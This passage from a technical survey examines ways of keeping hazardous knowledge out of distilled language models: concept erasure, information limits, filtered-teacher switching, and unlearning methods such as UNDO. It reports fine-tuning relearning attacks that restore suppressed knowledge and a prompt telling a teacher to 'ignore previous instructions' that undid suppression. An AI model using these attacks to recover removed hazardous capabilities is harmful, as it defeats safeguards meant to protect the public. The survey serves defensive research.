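| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
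| Diagnosing a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosing a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The second row shows that images erased with LEACE still add information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gives. A standard check would have passed LEACE anyway, because the score of 0.804 is below the AUROC of 0.886 for predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone.

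TC-LEACE, the remedy from He and colleagues that erases within each diagnosis group, barely changed nonlinear leakage. It does avoid O-LEACE's problem, because it uses a single linear map that needs no labels once fitted. On the face photographs, it outperformed LEACE for linear classifiers only when the attributes were strongly associated, and the planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

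He and colleagues also tried a label-dependent method that, like O-LEACE, subtracts the average difference between classes using each image's own label. Across three encoders, the neural network's score for detecting tubes within a diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher with this method than on the unerased images. This is good evidence that EleutherAI's warning applies to real data.

### Nonlinear erasers

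Several methods try to hide a concept from nonlinear networks as well. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, train a neural network to transform the hidden states. Their method, KRaM, uses the rate-distortion function, which estimates how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors with a permitted error $\epsilon$:

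$$R(V)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\left(I+\frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}VV^\top\right)$$

Here $V$ holds $n$ transformed states of width $d$, one per row. The more the states spread out, the larger $R(V)$ becomes. A second quantity, $R(V\mid K)$, uses the same formula but sets the entry of $VV^\top$ for any two passages with different labels to zero. KRaM then maximizes

$$R(V\mid K)-\lambda\,\lvert R(V)-b\rvert$$

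where $b$ is the value of $R$ for the original states and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term pushes apart passages with the same label. The second keeps the total volume roughly constant, so the classes have to spread into each other.

The accompanying proofs bound the value of this objective, but not how well a network can predict the concept from the transformed representations. The evidence for erasure comes from probes. A neural network's accuracy at identifying gender from word vectors fell from 100% to 52.6%, close to the 50.2% it achieved on random vectors. Accuracy at detecting makeup in photographs fell only from 85.7% to 69.6%. KRaM also destroyed a good deal of other information in the word vectors, whose score on a word-similarity test dropped from 0.70 to 0.48. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues left open how much of this loss was necessary.

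Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) argue in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that earlier methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear adversaries. Their eraser changes the representation in many small steps, so they can track how much usefulness it loses with each further reduction in leakage. The trade-off was better for more capable models, whose representations separate different features more cleanly. That is mildly encouraging for distillation, where the teacher is usually a strong model.

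*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents the method with the clearest theory. An encoder turns each hidden state into an erased one, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original from the erased state and the concept label. Because the decoder already has the label, the encoder doesn't have to preserve it. A second loss term penalizes statistical dependence between the erased state and the label. If reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is exactly zero, the erased state keeps as much information as any deterministic eraser can without revealing the concept.

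Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may satisfy neither condition, because it uses finite samples and is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Their eraser was better than Obliviator at hiding gender in biographies while preserving profession, but a developer would still have to rely on probes to tell whether a particular concept was gone.

### The limit on what can survive

Even an ideal eraser has to lose something. Let $X$ be the hidden state, $A$ the concept and $\tilde X$ the erased state, which the eraser computes from $X$ alone. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the limit: if $I(\tilde X;A)=0$, then

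$$I(\tilde X;X)\le H(X\mid A)$$

The proof is short. The concept affects $\tilde X$ only through $X$, so learning $A$ as well as $X$ reveals nothing more about $\tilde X$. Hence

$$I(\tilde X;X)=I(\tilde X;X,A)=I(\tilde X;A)+I(\tilde X;X\mid A)=I(\tilde X;X\mid A)\le H(X\mid A)$$

The unavoidable loss is at least $H(X)-H(X\mid A)=I(X;A)$, which is all the information that the state had about the concept.

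For example, suppose the hidden state $X$ takes eight equally likely values, written as three bits, and the first bit, $A$, is the hazardous one. The state has $H(X)=3$ bits of information, and $H(X\mid A)=2$ bits remain uncertain once $A$ is known. Deleting the first bit keeps the other two, and no eraser can keep more without revealing something about $A$.

A developer who accepts some leakage can keep more information about $X$. The *privacy funnel* gives the smallest possible leakage $I(\tilde X;A)$ for an eraser that keeps at least $u$ bits about $X$. This minimum is at least $u-H(X\mid A)$ and at most $u\,I(X;A)/H(X)$. In the example, keeping 2.5 bits means leaking at least half a bit. An eraser can reach this lower bound by tossing a fair coin for each passage, releasing the full state on heads and only its last two bits on tails. Releasing the full state with probability $\tfrac56$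 and a blank otherwise also keeps 2.5 bits, but leaks 0.83 bits.

In *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015) study the same trade-off in reverse, asking how much information can survive for a given leakage $\varepsilon$. At most $H(X\mid A)+\varepsilon$ can survive, so each bit kept beyond the perfect-erasure limit requires at least one bit of leakage.

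### When the limit is attainable

The derivations in *Fundamental Limits* assume that each hidden state occurs in only one class, so the state always determines the concept. If every hazardous state has an equally likely harmless counterpart, an eraser can reach the limit by giving both members of each pair the same output. In the eight-state example, it would pair 000 with 100, 001 with 101, and so on.

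When the classes can't be paired up like this, *Fundamental Limits* concludes that the limit is out of reach. That is true only for erasers that use no randomness. Take eight equally likely states again, but make only two of them hazardous. Now

$$H(X\mid A)=\tfrac14\log_2 2+\tfrac34\log_2 6\approx 2.19\text{ bits}$$

A deterministic eraser can produce at most two different outputs from the two hazardous states. The harmless states must produce those same outputs, so at most one bit of information remains.

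A randomized eraser does better. It numbers the harmless states from 1 to 6 and outputs the number. For the first hazardous state it outputs 1, 2 or 3 at random, and for the second 4, 5 or 6. Every number has probability $\tfrac16$ in both classes, so the output reveals nothing about the hazard. But someone who knew the class could work out the original state from the output, so $H(X\mid\tilde X,A)=0$. *Fundamental Limits* proves that this is the condition for equality, so the output keeps all 2.19 bits. Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026), in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, note that the limit is always attainable when the concept is a function of the representation.

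An eraser may be unable to reach this limit when the same state can occur in both classes. For a concept with two values, Coban and colleagues prove that it can do so only if every shared state is equally likely in both. The one-entry example from the discussion of O-LEACE doesn't meet this condition, because 0 has a probability of ½ in harmless passages and ¼ in hazardous ones. The formula gives a limit of 0.91 bits, but Asoodeh and colleagues prove that a two-valued representation correlated with the concept can't keep any information under perfect erasure, so the true maximum is zero.

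According to a formula from Coban and colleagues, an eraser that also uses the label could keep 0.70 bits in this case while revealing nothing about the concept. Using the label is therefore not harmful in itself. O-LEACE backfires because it equalizes only the averages.

Some information can always survive perfect erasure if the representation has more possible values than the concept, as any real hidden state does. *Fundamental Limits* presents this condition as necessary for perfect erasure, but a constant output erases any concept, so the condition matters only for keeping something useful. According to *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024), a linear program can calculate how much information can survive when the eraser doesn't see the label, but only if the joint distribution of states and labels is known. Nobody knows this distribution for hidden states with thousands of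 continuous entries.

*Fundamental Limits* had the same difficulty. Its eraser reached the limit on synthetic data with suitable distributions. The researchers had to estimate the distributions of real text embeddings from samples, so the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer applied, though their eraser still leaked less than its competitors.

### Hazards that overlap with ordinary science

If an eraser can reach the limit, erasing one yes-or-no label removes at most one bit of information from a hidden state. That is a small loss for a state with 2,560 entries, but the limit doesn't account for how useful each bit is, and the student may need the one that is lost.

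Suppose the second and third bits of the eight states record two textbook properties of a chemical, and a dangerous use of the chemical works exactly when the two properties match. Since $A$ is now the exclusive-or pattern, LEACE would remove nothing. A perfect eraser can still keep two of the three bits, but at most one bit about the pair of properties, because the other bit is whether they match. The student therefore loses half the information about two ordinary properties, neither of which is dangerous by itself. Simai and colleagues point out that, more generally, no eraser can fully remove a concept and fully preserve useful content that is statistically entangled with it. In their simulation, a weak dependence caused only slight damage, so the problem should be most serious for subjects such as virology, where useful and hazardous knowledge are hard to separate.

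A counterfactual teacher would have learned both textbook properties, and a student might well infer the dangerous use from them. Perfectly erasing the concept prevents this inference, at least through the hidden states, but only by removing knowledge the counterfactual teacher would have passed on.

Perfectly erasing whether a passage is hazardous can also make its hidden state indicate the wrong subject. Suppose half of all passages are about biology, a tenth of those are hazardous, and no other passages are. Then about 47% of harmless passages are about biology. An eraser that leaves every harmless state unchanged must make the hazardous states look like a random sample of harmless ones, so it has to give about 53% of hazardous passages a state from another subject. This removes little information. If the state records only whether a passage is hazardous biology, harmless biology or something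 else, it loses 0.29 of its 1.23 bits.

But the student also receives the text. If a passage is plainly about viruses and its target state belongs to a gardening column, the passage must be hazardous, because harmless biology never gets such a target. Although the erased state is independent of the hazard, anyone who can also see what the passages are about can use it to identify half of the hazardous ones. The conflict that He and colleagues proved for linear probes also holds for perfect erasure, so any state that is independent of the hazard but still informative about the subject must leak in this way.

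It would be better to replace the states for hazardous biology with states from harmless biology. In this example the erased state would still carry 0.05 bits about the hazard, because it shows whether a passage is about biology, but the student can already see that from the text. The developer then has to decide which harmless state should replace each hazardous one. The information limit is the same whichever state is chosen, but the choice greatly affects what the student learns. Replacing the state for a step in growing a pathogen with one for growing yeast might teach the student something sensible about laboratory work, while a state from a passage on bird migration would teach it nonsense. To choose well, the developer needs to model what a teacher with only harmless knowledge would have computed at that point in the text, and a filtered teacher is a direct way to do this.

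## Substituting a filtered teacher on flagged contexts

A developer can make a filtered teacher by training a model without the hazardous documents or by applying an unlearning method to the full teacher. If the filtered teacher replaces the full teacher only where the text becomes hazardous, the student should keep nearly all the benefit of learning from the full teacher.

### The switching rule

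Let $p_t$ be the full teacher's distribution at position $t$ and $r_t$ the filtered teacher's. A classifier reads the text and gives the position a score $a_t$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the context is hazardous. The developer picks a threshold $c$ and trains the student to match

$$\tilde p_t=\begin{cases} r_t & a_t\ge c\\ p_t & a_t<c\end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, the context about the technician ends with "added the". If the classifier flags this context, the student gets the filtered teacher's prediction of 70% for "buffer" and 30% for "sample", which masking could not produce. If the classifier misses it, the student gets the full teacher's prediction, including 20% for the hazardous reagent.

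A softer version blends the two teachers in proportion to the score:

$$\tilde p_t=(1-a_t)\,p_t+a_t\,r_t$$

With a score of 0.9, the reagent keeps a probability of 2%. The student may still be able to learn from that, since partial masking gave much less than proportional protection in Zhou and colleagues' image classifiers.

Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities suppresses the reagent much more. If the filtered teacher gives it 0.01%, the same weights bring it down to about 0.02%, because a very low probability from either teacher keeps the combined probability low. But this also suppresses harmless technical words that the filtered teacher never learned. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) similarly builds a teacher by combining logits. It adjusts a model's logits using two auxiliary models, then trains the original model to match the result on the text to be forgotten, so that only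 one model has to run afterwards.

For hazardous knowledge, hard switching with a low threshold is probably better than blending, which keeps a little of the full teacher's prediction in every flagged context. The low threshold matters because a hard switch uses the full teacher's prediction unchanged for any context that scores below it, such as one that scores 0.4 when the threshold is 0.5.

### Competent and incompetent teachers

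The switching rule comes from research on deleting personal data from classifiers. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, gave one student two teachers. The competent teacher $T_s$ is the original classifier, and the incompetent teacher $T_d$ is a network with random weights. For an image $x$, let $l=1$ if the student should forget it and $l=0$ otherwise. The loss is

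$$\mathcal L(x,l)=(1-l)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(T_s(x)\,\|\,S(x)\bigr)+l\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(T_d(x)\,\|\,S(x)\bigr)$$

Here the flag $l$ is never wrong, because the data owner knows which images to delete. The student started as a copy of the competent teacher and trained for one epoch on all the images to forget and 30% of the others.

One experiment merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones and made a ResNet-18 forget part of a broad class. Its accuracy on rockets, part of a vehicle class, fell from 82% to 2%, close to the 3% of a model retrained without rockets. Its accuracy on babies, part of a class of people, fell only from 93% to 77%. A model retrained without babies scored 82%, since a network that has seen other people can usually tell that a baby is a person. A counterfactual teacher would likewise still know whatever it could work out from harmless science.

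Random predictions differ from those of a model that never saw the forgotten data, though. An attack that estimates the probability that an image was in a model's training data gave rockets 0.98 for the original model, 0.52 for the retrained one and 0.00 for the student. Chundawat and colleagues also tried an incompetent teacher trained for one epoch on half of the retained data. This reduced the divergence between the student's predictions and the retrained model's from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets, but increased it from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms.

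How good the substitute has to be probably depends on what it is used for. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) stopped training its teacher at accuracies between 30% and 99% and found that the quality of unlearning barely changed. But a substitute for a language model must also make sensible predictions on harmless text that the classifier flags by mistake.

Later tests of the two-teacher method found problems that accuracy doesn't reveal. Dehghani and colleagues applied it to ten image classes, and accuracy on eight of them fell to 0%. One relearning attack then brought all ten back to between 70% and 98%. These figures don't subtract what a model that had never seen the class would gain from the same attack. *RULER* (2026) adapted the random teacher to tabular data. The models passed tests of their outputs, but when they were trained to forget 1% of the records, they placed those records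 further from the retained ones than models produced by any of four other methods did. A model that had never seen the records would presumably place them near similar ones.

### Gated knowledge transfer

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, proposed a related method that is closer to ordinary distillation because the student starts from random weights. It uses one teacher and a gate that discards any input for which that teacher gives a forgotten class a probability of 1% or more. The method assumes the original images are unavailable, so a generator network creates inputs on which teacher and student disagree. On CIFAR-10, an All-CNN student scored 81.97% on the retained classes and 0% on the forgotten one, compared with 85.72% and 0% for a retrained model.

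The 0% accuracy on the forgotten class depends on when training stops. The researchers reported the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the retained classes among those that still scored zero on the forgotten one. When an All-CNN student trained for longer on handwritten digits, its accuracy on the forgotten digit recovered, rising sharply around epoch 250, although every input had passed the gate. They explain that the generator produces inputs the student hasn't learned to classify, and eventually only the forgotten class is left. An ordinary corpus has no generator targeting these gaps, but the experiment shows that a student can learn a class from inputs to which the teacher assigns that class less than 1% probability. The student also matched the teacher's activations on those inputs, which may have helped it learn the class.

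Zhang and colleagues found that the stricter 1% rule kept out the forgotten class, while their looser screening of inputs did not. But the rule also cut All-CNN students' accuracy on the retained classes to 55.2% on house numbers and 57.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.4% and 84.9% without a gate. Part of this loss occurred because the generator produced more and more inputs that the gate rejected. A filtered teacher would let the student learn something from those inputs too.

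### What classifier errors cost

Suppose the student trains on $10^{12}$ tokens, of which 0.1% are hazardous. The classifier flags 95% of the hazardous tokens and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones.

| | Hazardous tokens | Benign tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (filtered teacher) | $9.5\times10^{8}$ | about $10^{10}$ |
| Not flagged (full teacher) | $5\times10^{7}$ | about $9.9\times10^{11}$ |

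The full teacher therefore still supplies the targets for 50 million hazardous tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker undid the effect of data filtering with only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the 50 million tokens would be scattered through a vast corpus instead of concentrated in one fine-tuning run, but 50 million is still a substantial number.

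The classifier's errors probably won't be spread evenly. A classifier that doesn't recognize a technique, or performs poorly in a language, may miss nearly every passage about that technique or in that language. Average recall could be 95% while recall for one dangerous method is close to zero.

About 91% of the flagged tokens are benign, but these false positives make up only 1% of all benign text. They affect a larger share of a subject's text when they are concentrated there. For example, if 2% of the corpus is harmless biology and all the false positives fall within it, the weaker, filtered teacher supplies the targets for half of that biology text.

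Missed hazards are usually worse than false alarms, so the developer should accept many more false alarms to catch more hazards. For instance, a threshold that raised recall to 99.5% and the false-positive rate to 5% would leave 5 million hazardous tokens with the full teacher and send 50 billion benign ones to the filtered teacher. If the filtered teacher is nearly as good on ordinary text, the student would lose little from those false alarms. Rathi and Radford found that filtering training text can be robust to noisy labels, given enough pre-training compute. That is somewhat reassuring, but a missed token in their experiments exposed the model only to the token itself, whereas here it would also expose the student to the full teacher's probabilities for every alternative.

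The developer can flag whole documents or single tokens. If a book of 100,000 tokens contains 500 hazardous ones, flagging the whole book means the weaker teacher also handles the 99,500 harmless tokens, while leaving it unflagged means the full teacher handles the hazardous ones. Flagging only the 500 hazardous tokens avoids both problems. *SHRED* (2026), an unlearning method, also treats tokens individually. Within a passage to be forgotten, it lowers the logits of some tokens and keeps the model's original predictions as targets on the benign ones, so it needs no separate set of text to retain.

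Token flags are harder to get right, because the teacher's predictions can be dangerous even where the text is harmless. A developer might therefore also flag many tokens on either side of each suspicious one, or the whole paragraph that contains it.

### Why perfect flags are not enough

Even if a classifier flagged every hazardous passage, the student would still learn from the full teacher on the rest. Suppose the hazardous documents reveal that a laboratory keeps dangerous samples in Lyon, and a harmless document mentions that the same laboratory keeps its archives in Geneva. After "the laboratory has a building in", the full teacher may give a high probability to both cities. The student would then learn about Lyon, even though the sentence and its actual next word, "Geneva", are harmless.

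Most differences will be much smaller than this, like the difference between 75% and 70% for "buffer". But experiments on subliminal learning show that even unrelated text can transmit a trait, and small differences add up over many tokens. Suppose the KL divergence between the full teacher and the counterfactual one averages only $10^{-6}$ nats per token on unflagged text. Over $10^{12}$ tokens sampled from the full teacher, the expected evidence about which teacher produced them is a million nats, enough to identify it with near certainty. A student might never turn this evidence into a usable skill, but the signal is far from independent of the hazardous training.

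*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports a preliminary experiment with something close to perfect flags. The experiment removed the unwanted text and distilled the original teacher on what remained. This worked fairly well when the unwanted ability was Korean, but it was ineffective with a model of simple children's stories. English text elicits little of a teacher's Korean, whereas different kinds of children's stories have a lot in common. Hazardous biology seems closer to the children's stories.

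The developer could instead run both teachers on every token, flag the tokens where their predictions differ by more than a set limit, and use the filtered teacher there. Every target would then be close to the filtered teacher's, whatever the subject of the text. But this would also flag tokens where the predictions differ only because the full teacher is better, and lowering the limit to zero would amount to using the filtered teacher everywhere. With any flag, the student can learn from the full teacher only if some of that teacher's influence remains.

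### Hidden states from two teachers

Switching teachers is simple for logits when the teachers share a tokenizer, because each logit corresponds to the same token in both. It is harder for hidden states, because nothing in separate training makes two models represent the same idea along the same direction.

Suppose the full teacher represents "this is about a liquid" as $(1,0)$ and the filtered teacher represents it as $(0,1)$. If flagged and unflagged contexts are equally common, a student that can't tell them apart does best by producing the average, $(0.5,0.5)$, which matches neither teacher. A student that can tell them apart does better by recording whether the context is flagged and changing coordinates accordingly. Feature distillation would then train the student to detect hazardous contexts, and the student would waste capacity storing the same ideas twice.

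The developer could give each teacher its own learned map from the student's hidden states. But a map that is discarded after training can absorb the difference between the teachers, just as it can absorb an erasure, so the student might store the full teacher's version of the states in all contexts. The developer could instead fit a rotation that aligns the two teachers' states on harmless text, but the alignment can't be exact if one teacher has features that the other lacks.

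A filtered teacher made by unlearning starts from the full teacher's weights, so the two probably share most of their hidden-state coordinates. However, some unlearning methods disturb the hidden states on flagged text, which are the ones the filtered teacher is meant to supply. RMU pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, and a student trained to match them would learn to mark every hazardous passage with that direction. The simplest solution is to match hidden states only on unflagged text, or not at all. The second option is safer, because the first still copies the full teacher's internal states.

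### A suppressed teacher for every token

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* uses a teacher that suppresses the unwanted ability to supply the target for every token, including those in the unwanted text, so it doesn't need to switch between teachers. Before testing this, the researchers ran a control to separate the teacher's effect from that of the student's starting weights.

The control experiment used Korean, and a second version used arithmetic. The Korean model had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens of each language. The arithmetic model had 300 million parameters and learned all four operations, while its clean teacher learned only addition and subtraction. In both settings, one student already had the unwanted ability and the other started from random weights.

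Next they fine-tuned the students for 500 steps on the unwanted material, about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result at each point. For both Korean and arithmetic, only the randomly initialized student relearned as slowly as the clean teacher, and this pattern appeared at every learning rate.

Even a perfect filtered teacher therefore can't remove hazardous knowledge that the student starts with. The two-teacher method starts the student as a copy of the original model, which probably explains why Dehghani and colleagues could restore forgotten classes so easily.

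### Unlearn-and-Distill

Developers rarely have a clean teacher, so the researchers used three unlearning methods to make suppressed teachers. Gradient Difference raises the next-token loss on unwanted text and lowers it on text to retain. Maximizing Entropy trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary on unwanted text. RMU scrambles the activations on unwanted text and keeps activations on other text near their original values. The researchers then distilled each suppressed teacher into a randomly initialized student of the same size, a procedure they call Unlearn-and-Distill.

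Maximizing Entropy worked best as a first step. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what a model would get by guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, and raised the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, it cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, but also cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. Suppression seems to do more damage to the wanted abilities when they are closely related to the unwanted one.

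All three suppressed teachers regained the ability quickly when fine-tuned. Their students took much longer in both settings, and some relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic. Its student had a worse teacher, which still answered 6.8% of the unwanted questions correctly and only 62% of the wanted ones.

An attack can succeed even when relearning is slow. In arithmetic, even the model that had never seen multiplication or division reached about 50% accuracy under the strongest attack. A developer who releases a student's weights should expect a determined attacker to teach the model the subject from scratch.

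The students read Korean text throughout training but learned almost nothing from it, because their only loss trained them to match the suppressed teacher. Pipelines that also use the ordinary next-token loss would have to filter the text as well, or drop that loss wherever the text might be hazardous.

### UNDO's compute and labelling costs

Training a student from random weights is expensive. The researchers' cheaper variant, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. If $\theta$ holds the suppressed model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from

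$$\theta_0=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha=0$ the student is the suppressed model itself, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it has fully random weights. Distillation stops when the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material or has gone through the training data once.

Greater damage made the students more resistant to relearning, but repairing them took more compute. In the language setting, resistance grew roughly in proportion to compute, while in arithmetic it didn't change much until $\alpha$ reached at least 0.55. The noise scale $\beta$ mattered less. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. With about 30% of the compute, it achieved only half of the robustness. But a developer who already planned to distill a new student would need most of this compute anyway, and the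 unlearning step adds very little to it.

The researchers needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas perfect filtering needs a label for everything. The saving is smaller than it looks, because a developer could train a classifier on the same few labels and use it to label the rest of the corpus, as Rathi and Radford did with classifiers that needed little compute. The researchers reply that unlearning also lets a developer test and improve a suppressed teacher's behaviour before distillation, while the effects of a data filter become clear only after training. They also argue that harmful abilities can arise from combinations of harmless facts, which a data filter may not catch.

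### The test on hazardous knowledge

The researchers also tested UNDO on the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP, using Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The benchmark's hazardous and harmless texts differ in many ways unrelated to hazard, and unlearning could exploit those differences. To make the two collections more alike, the researchers had another model write questions and answers from both. A developer who used the original texts to train a flag for hazardous contexts would probably face the same problem.

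UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, measured against the strongest of seven kinds of attack. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88% on average, and balanced safety and usefulness no better than competing methods did. The researchers blame limited compute. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training data, whereas the language setting needed about 35% at $\alpha=0.6$.

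For this reason the experiment on hazardous knowledge used $\alpha=0.25$ with no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. The MMLU score, originally 0.55, recovered only to 0.49. With $\alpha=0.35$ it reached 0.37, and with $\alpha=0.6$ it stayed at 0.25, the score for guessing. The student therefore inherited most of its teacher's weights. The Korean control suggests that this is the wrong kind of student, and the paper has no WMDP result for a randomly initialized one.

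The method also depends on thorough suppression. In another experiment with children's stories, the researchers made a teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a small student, which still easily relearned how to tell them. They think a teacher can stop showing an ability while its logits still reveal it. They tested only fine-tuning attacks, so other ways of drawing out the knowledge might work better.

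### Does a suppressed teacher contain a switch of its own?

Critics of the paper suspect that a model unlearned with RMU behaves roughly like a switch, producing noise when it detects hazardous text and otherwise predicting as the original model would. If so, using it as the teacher on all text is little different from using the full teacher with a classifier, and the student still receives the full teacher's predictions on harmless text. The researchers agree about the noise but expect small changes to the predictions on harmless text to matter too, though neither side has tested this.

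*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the critics some support. It studied models unlearned by redirecting their activations, as RMU does, and found that fine-tuning on a few samples related to the forgotten material fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated samples didn't. Fine-tuning on one WMDP subject, such as biology, also restored knowledge of the other, cybersecurity. Biology samples contain little about cybersecurity, so the fine-tuning must have disabled something that suppressed both subjects.

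Distillation can at least make suppression harder to undo with a prompt. *DUET* tested this on 500 questions about Harry Potter. Telling the prompted teacher to ignore previous instructions undid much of the suppression, but the distilled student, which no longer needed the prompt, kept its low scores. The student began as the original model, though, so its resistance to a prompt is little evidence of what its weights contain. *SHRED* also starts from the original model and reports resistance to relearning, which seems to conflict with the Korean result. One of its tests is TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious facts, which may be easier to remove than years of published science learned in pre-training.

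### Switching or using the filtered teacher throughout

If the filtered teacher never saw the hazardous documents, using it for every token satisfies independence without a classifier at distillation time, because nothing the student receives depends on whether another model trained on those documents. Any hazardous text that slipped past the filter would still affect the teacher, but this is also true when the filtered teacher is used only on flagged contexts. A teacher suppressed by unlearning doesn't guarantee independence, because its weights come from training on hazardous documents. The case for using an unlearned teacher rests on the relearning curves, which are encouraging for Korean and arithmetic but much less informative for WMDP.

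Switching between teachers is worthwhile only if the full teacher is noticeably better than the filtered one on text that the classifier leaves alone. A teacher trained without 0.1% of the data should be almost as good on subjects far from the hazard, such as history or cooking. The gap is likely to be widest in neighbouring subjects such as ordinary virology, but a cautious classifier flags much of that text, so the student gets the filtered teacher there anyway. On the neighbouring text that isn't flagged, the full teacher has an advantage, but its predictions are also most likely to reflect the hazardous documents.

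A developer who has a good filtered teacher should therefore use it throughout and start the student from random weights. The main obstacle is the price of a second frontier model. If the only clean model available is much smaller or older, using it everywhere would weaken the student in every subject, and switching between teachers may be the only affordable choice. The classifier should then flag whole fields instead of individual procedures, so that the full teacher teaches history and programming but no biology. This would protect against hazards in biology much better than a narrow flag, but the student would learn only as much biology as the weaker teacher can pass on.
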